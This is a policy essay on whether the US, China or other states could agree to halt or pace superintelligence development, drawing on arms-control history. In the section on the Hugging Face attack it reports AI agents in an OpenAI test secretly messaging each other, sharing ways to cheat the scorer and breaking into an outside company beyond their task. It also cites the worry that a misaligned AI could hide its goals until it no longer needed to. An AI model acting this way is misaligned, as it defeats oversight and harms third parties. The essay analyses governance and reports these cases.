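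China may not think it is losing the AI race. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. The Chinese government might doubt that such a short lead would decide anything. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would give China less reason to want a deal, but that the United States would have more reason to want one if China caught up.

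The same critic objects that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI learn on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the president and Xi Jinping threaten each other by telephone until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. The author answered that the team chose a loose structure on purpose and would accept a better one. A better one may be hard to find, because two voters cannot break a tie and neither power is likely to let third countries cast the deciding vote. That reluctance probably also explains why both plans give other states so little formal power.

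In Plan A, those states become what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for data centres, AI access and a share of the wealth. This looks like a much better offer to outsiders than MIRI's treaty, under which a country that joined could keep using roughly the AI it already had. Under Plan A, outsiders' share of computing power almost quadruples while the total grows enormously, and their companies may catch up with the frontier.

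People at both organisations cite wartime alliances as evidence that rivals can cooperate this closely. Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft, compares its coalition to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even as Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project. His example shows that governments can work together without trust. But by the time the two countries became allies, Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and no country has suffered a comparable attack from superintelligence.

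Plan A's proponents do not think the deal is likely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3–15%, and a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. It argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. That seems right about how the deal starts, but the scenario is more useful on what could go wrong afterwards. The most serious problem at that stage comes from the computing power that Plan A keeps adding.

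### Dry tinder

Forethought argues that if Plan A broke down, an intelligence explosion could be much faster than if there had been no deal. The deal holds back software progress from about 2030, but countries go on building data centres, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without it would be about 25 times faster and take about two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

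Algorithmic discoveries add to the danger. Companies would have to publish them, including those that regulators then ban, so a government that broke the deal could start using years of banned improvements at once. Each government would know this about the others, and might break the deal first for fear that another was about to.

Whether this is a decisive objection to Plan A depends on how dangerous an unregulated race would be. If the race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster intelligence explosion after a failed deal would add little to the risk. But if the risk from the race is nearer 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

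The AI Futures Project's answer to this problem is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running. If either side cheated, the other could cut off permission and destroy the buildings, returning both roughly to where they were before the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

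Forethought doubts that a government could stop a cheating rival by destroying its data centres. Cheating might take days to detect, and the intelligence explosion might itself last only days. The rival could also defend its data centres or copy its models elsewhere before losing them. Forethought's biggest doubt is whether the government would decide to strike, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here protect the cheat. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

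The deal is harder to enforce with more members. If Europe reached the frontier, it would presumably place some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. If Europe then cheated, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the data centres it couldn't reach itself, and China and Europe could cheat together. Plan A offers other countries data centres as a reason to join, but this also increases the number of countries that could break the deal.

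Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, with a ban on new computing capacity and slow, controlled progress in software. It admits that this has drawbacks too, because secret projects can obtain leaked software advances more easily than data centres. MIRI's draft avoids much, but not all, of the problem by banning research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, because supervised chip production could continue, a country breaking out of the treaty might need little time to build a superintelligence, whereas dismantling the supply chain might add a decade or more. They would keep the chips because they want people to go on using existing AI and think inspectors can track the chips.

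### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy between the two governments has been far more modest than either plan. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) traces it to November 2023, when both governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva six months later. The main result came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Donald Trump then returned to office with a policy that favoured innovation over regulation. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) described the Trump administration as "aggressively dismissing" global governance of AI, and expected China's influence in international organisations to grow as a result.

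Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and a proposal for a dialogue on reducing AI risks followed. A commentary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the meeting as significant for sustaining dialogue and for a shared understanding of "bottom lines", but did not claim an immediate breakthrough. The commentary is an academic reading, not Chinese policy, but nothing in it suggests that China was ready to accept a limit on AI capability.

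Not all supporters of the dialogue want it to lead to a treaty. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in July that it should remain an exchange of technical best practice on problems such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, without arms-control negotiations. They want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts, because the Geneva meeting stalled over mismatched delegations.

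The nuclear pledge and a dialogue of this kind both belong near the beginning of MIRI's scheme. Scher and colleagues would use the pledge as a precedent for the promise about cyberattacks. The dialogue could give officials the regular contact that the second stage requires. But MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, while by the third stage the two governments would have to negotiate over who may make, buy and use AI chips.

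## Do governments follow a country that restrains itself?

If Washington and Beijing are not ready to negotiate limits on AI, one country could still stop first and hope that others copy it. People who expect this to work believe that every government would want to stop if it understood the danger. The subtitle of Miotti's June 2026 essay calling for an American ban is "No country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a similar argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They answer, "Not if they understand the threat," and point out that even North Korea, which flouted international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win. On this view, one country's ban on superintelligence might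 prompt others to think the matter through and stop for their own sakes.

### Whose interest is it?

The argument is that no government gains by building superintelligence if it would almost certainly kill everyone, and that governments will come to believe it would. Few people would dispute the first claim, but the second is a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction, though they think the real odds are nothing like that. But Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. A government that accepted that estimate would see odds much closer to that gamble than to certain extinction. Miotti also concedes that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously.

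In its summary of the draft treaty, MIRI describes the shared interest more narrowly. It writes that nobody wants to build superhuman machines "which subsequently go rogue", but that AI also has real benefits. A government that expects its own machines to stay under control can agree with this and still build them.

Weaker states have a further reason to want a ban. eva b's summary of the middle-powers agreement explains that a country that cannot compete to build superintelligence may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Such a country would lose even if someone managed to control superintelligence, so a general ban suits it at almost any level of extinction risk. The idea of a shared interest therefore fits governments that could not build superintelligence anyway better than it fits those that might.

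A national ban could still change minds if it required the country to give up something valuable. A government that closes its own leading laboratories gives stronger evidence that it takes the risk of extinction seriously than one that only makes speeches about it. The same law is weaker evidence when it comes from a country that has no such laboratories. The past cases therefore matter for what the first mover (the country that restrained itself before its rivals did) gave up, as well as for who followed.

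| First mover | What it gave up | Did it still want it? | Who followed | Did they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | Not much | The Soviet Union and others signed a treaty in 1972, based on a British draft that predated the American move | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | Nuclear tests | Yes | The United States refused | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 |
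| Soviet Union, 1991 | Nuclear tests | Less, after losing its main test site | France and the United States, both in 1992 | The United States has not tested since; France held a last series in 1995–96 |
| United States, 1992 | Nuclear tests | Partly | 66 national leaders signed a test-ban treaty on its first day in 1996 | Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, all non-signatories, have tested since |
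| Belgium and others, from 1995 | Anti-personnel landmines | Mostly not | More than 160 states, but not the United States, Russia or China | Largely, but five members moved to leave in 2025 |
| Non-nuclear states, 2017 | The right to nuclear weapons | They had none | No nuclear-armed state | Nothing to dismantle |

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities over the next few years. Four months before the announcement, Britain, which had already given up its own programme, had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier negotiators had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. The two superpowers settled the final wording of the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments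 signed it in April 1972.

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive programme at the very end of 1971. This undercuts the case as a model of how restraint spreads. Some 40 to 50 sites eventually took part, including at least seven or eight reserve plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The superpowers had removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft, so nobody could easily check. After a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme, and failed.

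*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies on defectors, memoirs and interviews to explain why Moscow did "essentially the opposite" of Washington, because the Soviet documents are still secret. Its central figure is Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the top of the Communist Party. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. The leadership would pay for weapons but not for medicine, so he probably argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new weapons. Several scientists who knew the programme said he had no personal interest in biological weapons. The generals wanted any technology that the Americans might have, and keeping the programme secret looked easy.

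American deception may have made the example harder to believe. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information since 1965, and after the 1969 announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the American programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that this "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be true, because false reports could have enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have had anyway.

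The United States also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that these weapons were of limited use because they could harm the side that released them, and that nuclear weapons were a superior substitute. British analysts at the time thought biological weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect" to the hydrogen bomb. A ban also favoured the major powers, since poorer states might have used biological weapons to narrow the gap with them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The treaty limiting missile defences seems to fit this pattern, since the United States left it once the technology began to look workable.

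MIRI could fairly object that none of these technologies resembles superintelligence, which MIRI believes would kill its owner. Biological weapons come closest, because an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it. Zilinskas reasons that against China, Soviet planners would have had to avoid smallpox, which could have spread across borders, but could have used the Marburg virus, which he classes as noncontagious. The Soviet programme did turn Marburg into a weapon. People who want a dangerous technology can respond to the danger by looking for a version they think they can control. An AI company that promises to solve the control problem before it builds superintelligence is doing something similar, and its government may believe the promise.

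### Nuclear tests

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is a harder case for the idea that governments follow a country that restrains itself, because the Soviet military still wanted to test. The halt began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Gorbachev invited the United States to join. Time reported that the Reagan administration dismissed the offer as a propaganda ploy and began to listen only in December, when Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors. That month, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985) called for better verification before any limits on testing.

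Even if inspections had reassured the United States about Soviet cheating, it had other reasons to keep testing. A State Department spokesman said in August 1986 that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The Nuclear Museum notes that joining would also have stopped the development of Reagan's planned missile defence.

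In December 1986, seven senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, advised the Central Committee to resume nuclear testing. Their secret paper, published in translation by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counts 23 American tests during the moratorium. The officials thought the halt had been politically valuable but that continuing it might harm Soviet security. They proposed to wait for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, and to stop again whenever the United States did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology, Soviet tests began again on 26 February 1987. Later that year, while both countries were testing, the two governments agreed to open full-scale negotiations on ending tests.

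The next attempt went better. Protests in Kazakhstan had forced Moscow to close its main test site. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, Gorbachev announced another moratorium on 5 October 1991, and members of Congress responded with a bill for a reciprocal halt. President George H. W. Bush very reluctantly signed the resulting law in October 1992. By then François Mitterrand had announced a French moratorium, which apparently surprised the French military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). Britain had to stop too, because it tested its warheads in Nevada.

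The United States had less to fear from stopping its tests than in 1986, because the Soviet Union was falling apart. It had also carried out 1,054 tests by then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, so one more would have taught it relatively little.

Domestic politics also mattered. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) credits the 1985 moratorium with a substantial effect on Western public opinion. Democrats in Congress had also long pressed Reagan and Bush to stop testing if other countries did. The weapons laboratories still asked for all 15 further tests that the 1992 law allowed. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was unconvinced, and a laboratory director said, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing. The White House then enforced a minimum of $3.6 billion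 a year for the weapons programme, and the laboratories spent some of it on computer simulations that could replace explosions.

This is probably the best historical support for the halt plans. One country's restraint gave politicians in a rival country something to campaign with, and they eventually won. But the American law came just over seven years after Gorbachev's first moratorium, and the laboratories got both compensation and a substitute for testing. AI companies would presumably want compensation too, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable model. If a Western country went first, its restraint would also have to influence China, where legislators cannot force a halt on their government. The Kazakh protests show that public anger can sometimes change policy in a one-party state, although that state was already weak when they happened.

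American restraint on nuclear testing has lasted, but it still depends on what other countries do. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Donald Trump ordered American tests to resume "on an equal basis", citing other countries' programmes.

### Treaties that the major powers stayed out of

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines is the usual example of smaller countries leading the way. Belgium banned the mines by national law in 1995, other governments adopted their own restrictions, and within three years they had a treaty. More than 160 states eventually joined, and many destroyed their stocks. The United States, Russia and China did not join because they wanted to keep the option of using mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some members began to want mines again,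 and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to withdraw.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, has had even less effect on the countries it was meant to change. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. South Africa, which is a member, built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. That is about as demanding an example as a country can set, and none of the nine has followed it.

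Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why smaller states accept limits that major powers refuse. Minor powers often depend on a major power for protection, and an arms race with their neighbours would probably leave them less safe. A major power has no comparable protector and has been unwilling to rely on a coalition of smaller states instead of its own weapons. If that is right, superintelligence bans in many small countries would do little to reassure Washington or Beijing.

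The United States banned aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. This example looks more encouraging, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

These cases are few and not a random sample. Still, the one outright refusal by a rival came in 1985, when the first mover clearly valued what it was giving up. Where restraint spread widely, the governments that joined usually had little use for what they renounced or had found a replacement.

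### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI without stopping anyone from developing it. This is a milder restraint than a halt and should be easier to copy. South Korea passed a framework law in December 2024, with special duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the European rules for high-risk systems. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with graded levels of risk the same month. The legal category of "general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do many different tasks, comes from the EU Act.

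*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives some measure of how much of the Act's substance other governments have adopted. It reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU itself, provision by provision, for rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous practices and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

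The prohibitions are even further from what a halt would need. Schwab and colleagues found that they address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on superintelligence has to apply before anyone builds it, but a rule against using AI for fraud, for example, takes effect after the system is built. Most of the binding instruments also do not define general-purpose AI, so a government that wanted to copy a British or American ban would often have to write the definitions first.

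European rules may also reach other countries through companies. Many firms adopted EU data-protection standards everywhere because running two systems cost too much. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that this is less likely with AI, since a developer can sell the same model worldwide and prepare the extra paperwork only for European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so signatories will follow them everywhere. Even if that is right, the companies would be acting to protect their access to the European market, which would not require their home governments to be persuaded.

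The EU then delayed part of its own law. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earliest of these duties had been due in August 2026. The delay could be a sign that a government will not keep restraining its companies while others race ahead, which was Miotti's own worry about purely national laws. Some evidence supports this reading. The European Commission presented the amendment as part of a drive for competitiveness. The French developer Mistral had earlier lobbied for looser rules on general-purpose AI, arguing that strict ones would stop European firms from catching up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note.

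But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which would have been a problem whatever the United States and China did. The EU postponed only some of the expensive requirements. It left the separate rules for general-purpose models in place, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images. The EU chose this delay even though it had no frontier developer to hold back, so a country that gave up a leading position in AI would probably face stronger pressure to change course.

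### What a first ban could add

A country that bans superintelligence at home could give other governments a text to work from. Britain did this with biological weapons, and Sobel's bill might do it for superintelligence. Powers that join later may remove the provisions they dislike, as the superpowers did with the inspections in Britain's draft.

The country would also become a more committed advocate, because it would have a reason to press others to stop once its own companies had. It could no longer be accused of asking for a sacrifice it had not made. It could probably find early members among states with no prospect of building superintelligence, and they would provide staff, money and a place to meet. Browne's proposal for Britain looks most plausible as a plan for this early stage of a treaty.

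None of the cases shows one country's restraint alone persuading a powerful state to stop something it expected to gain from continuing. The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests for a year and a half to get the United States to do the same, but the United States kept testing.

The American law of 1992 suggests a way to reduce the disadvantage of going first. It stopped nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a limited number afterwards, and required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 only if other countries had stopped by then. Clinton could therefore negotiate while restraining the United States, with a public deadline. Congress could write a similar ban on superintelligence, which would suspend development at once and become permanent if China stopped by a fixed date. In its summary of ways to avoid extinction from AI, MIRI accepts that an American pause might serve as leverage for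 a global one, provided that other countries' AI did not yet pose a threat. But it thinks an international pause would probably be safer and politically easier to achieve.

A country that pauses AI development alone may lose its lead before others agree to a treaty. Stopping nuclear tests carried less of this risk because a country keeps the weapons it has, and they still deter its enemies during negotiations. The test-ban treaty was ready to sign almost four years after the American law suspending tests. By MIRI's rough estimate, China would catch up with a paused United States in about six months.

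## Can a working halt or an AI accident convince reluctant governments?

A government that ignores another country's sacrifice may still respond to evidence. The halt plans rely on evidence that states can enforce a halt while people keep using most AI, and evidence that continuing development is dangerous. Countries can try to show that enforcement works by writing laws and testing inspection equipment. Convincing evidence of danger would probably have to come from an accident, and one happened in July 2026.

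### Can anyone enforce a halt?

ControlAI's contribution is mostly legal drafting: definitions of superintelligence, outlines of an international agreement and national bills to put one into effect. Miotti and colleagues do not expect any parliament to pass these texts unchanged, but the drafts give critics specific wording to challenge and policymakers "a proof-of-concept that concrete measures can be taken". Sobel's bill is the best-known example. ControlAI also helped to submit a British amendment that would provide kill switches for AI emergencies. A draft bill shows that lawyers can write a ban, but a suspicious government would also want to know whether a regulator could find an illegal training run.

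MIRI would leave that question to its joint American and Chinese trials. Its draft would also permit narrow AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, to limit what countries lose by halting. For Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres large enough to declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. A single rich country could afford to equip its own data centres and invite foreign experts to try to cheat the system.

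The plans differ on how well such a system would have to perform. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two powers could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, more than 900 times what MIRI's draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s can do about 10²² operations in a week, so 15,000 could pass MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ in less than a day. A trial that found 98.5% of the chips would therefore support Plan A but fail by the standard of MIRI's draft, although MIRI would also rely on whistleblowers and intelligence services to find the rest.

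A national licensing system would be weaker evidence than a trial of this kind. It would show that a government can control its own companies, but a rival worries that the government itself will cheat, perhaps through a secret military project. Only outside inspectors can test for that. MIRI's joint trials would use them, but the trials can begin only after both powers agree to cooperate, so they cannot persuade a reluctant power to start.

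Even a successful trial may not persuade a reluctant government. In the summer of 1986, during Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that Moscow would accept some foreign monitoring on its soil. It partly answered American complaints about verification, but the United States kept testing.

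With AI, the work of monitoring has barely begun. MIRI's scenario and Kokotajlo's advice to American policymakers both list chip tracking as still to be done. Astral Codex Ten says that something like Plan A's rule for new chips, under which factories supply only licensed customers, is already in place. But a sales licence doesn't show where a chip is a year later. Scott Alexander recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment, so at least some of this work still depends on philanthropy.

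AI safety institutes have spread much faster. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and by the end of 2024 the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had their own. These governments did copy one country's institution, but doing so required little of them. The institutes mostly test models that companies choose to share, and the British one started without legal power to demand a model or delay its release. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which under the AI Act can require documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine them and, if necessary, order a model off the European market. In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names.

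### Waiting for an alarm

Several of the plans also depend on something going wrong. MIRI hopes that a crisis or near miss might create the political will, and points out that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly have it. In Plan A's scenario, the US government changes its mind after several "Mythos moments", a reference to Anthropic's Mythos models. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

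Alexander presents Plan A as preparation for such a moment. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what happens next.

No country can cause such a crisis by passing a law. The crisis would also have to be large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. Kokotajlo gives a reason to doubt that one will come in time. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it had them and hide them until it no longer needed to, so earlier tests would look fine. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

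### The attack on Hugging Face

The warning shot Miotti had in mind began as a test of hacking skill, in which OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) software to break into. Each agent had to bring back a string of data as proof, but some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and shared more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat the automatic scorer.

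About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they had identified it as outside their assigned task. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

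The attack is good evidence that a leading developer could not reliably control systems it had already built. It is weaker evidence that more capable systems would cause human extinction, since the agents were trying to pass a test and did limited damage. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. A government that saw the incident as a security failure could accept those measures and let the company keep building stronger models. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators was much more worried, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

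The investigation also showed how much voluntary oversight depends on the company. OpenAI let three investigators in for six days, agreed on the scope with them and could redact non-public information. METR says its report flags any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also says that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

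California used its legal powers instead. In September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November he sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, safety institutes that cannot demand information might miss many such incidents.

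### A letter from inside the companies

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the tools would be there in case a slowdown became necessary, but the employees did not ask for one yet.

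The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count, the signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

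Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter still played down the danger. He objected that the "security measures" it calls for time to develop would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence.

The letter doesn't mention the attack. Its stated reason for concern is that companies may be close to automating AI research, and Anthropic's endorsement pointed to its own work on that subject, published the month before. The attack probably still helped to attract support. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown a need to put more resources into alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

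### What governments did next

The attack's influence on governments is easier to trace. In late September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for tighter control of frontier AI. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), opens by referring to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The signatories want companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would check compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the text, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,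 2026).

At the UN that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which Londono (2026) wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the commitment as in many ways a positive step.

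| Government | Response | Legal force | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 countries and the European Commission | Joint call for mandatory testing and shared incident reports | None | Ask UN members to consider a new body |
| United States | Commitment signed with AI companies | None | Trump rejected any international scheme |
| United Kingdom | Turned down the bill to ban superintelligence | None | Prime minister hopes to broker one during the G20 presidency |
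| California | Sued OpenAI under existing consumer and nuisance law | Court orders and penalties, if it wins | Not part of the suit |

None of these responses limits how capable a model may be. California's suit has the most legal force, but it seeks safer practices at one company. Britain's position is the least clear. The government rejected a domestic ban, but two months later, on 30 November, the prime minister told a committee of MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

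OpenAI's own pauses restrained it more directly than any of these governments did. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that by late September it had paused training for the second time since July. But a company can end its own pause at any time, and competitors can keep training in the meantime.

The American response counts against Plan A's account of how the US government changes its mind, because there was more than one alarm. Days before the White House signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had already written to Senate leaders, arguing that the summer's incidents made mandatory standards necessary. The president still chose a voluntary commitment. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that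 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December.

A few months is not long for governments to act, and the incidents were near misses. Governments could ignore them with little harm, so the incidents did not meet Chatham House's condition for rapid progress. An accident that killed many people might have a very different effect. For now, there is more evidence that near misses produce declarations than that they produce treaties.

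### When an alarm speeds up the race

A frightened government might also speed up its AI development. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, China is only a few months behind the United States as superintelligence approaches, which pressures the Americans to continue despite signs that their own AI has the wrong goals. Plan A has wiser American leaders and a better outcome, but neither scenario is evidence of what a real president would do.

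Alarms may affect China differently too. Friedman argues that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security and sees AI as a way to strengthen state power. A dramatic display of AI's abilities, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could therefore make the Party want more AI. Agents that break into a technology company without permission are alarming, but an intelligence service might pay a great deal for agents that would do it on command. Ovchinnikov's argument for Soviet biological weapons probably worked similarly.

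There is little evidence that the alarms of 2026 made anyone race harder. Trump's administration was already dismissing global governance of AI in 2025, well before the attack, so his speech at the UN is weak evidence of such an effect.

The effect of an accident probably depends on where it happens. A failure in an American laboratory gives Americans a reason to slow down, although Beijing might conclude only that American companies are careless. Washington would have a reason to speed up if China made a sudden breakthrough. The Hugging Face attack was fairly favourable to the case for restraint, because an American company had lost control of its own agents and no rival government was involved.

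If a worse accident persuaded both powers to stop, they would want an agreement within weeks. Plan A's monitoring equipment would not be ready in time, so at first they would have to rely on satellites, spies, shipping records and visiting inspectors. A country therefore has good reason to develop and test the equipment now, even if the tests convince no reluctant government. Governments could then check each other's compliance much sooner once they wanted a deal.

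## Can trade rules make staying outside too costly?

A government that ignores warnings about superintelligence may still care about its exports. The middle-powers agreement, which ControlAI wrote with Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, relies on this. It can start without the United States or China. Its members would restrict trade in AI with all countries outside it, so each new member would leave those countries with fewer customers and suppliers.

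### How the coalition would grow

States could sign at any time, but the agreement would take effect only when the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could show that it was willing to take part without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too small to hurt anyone.

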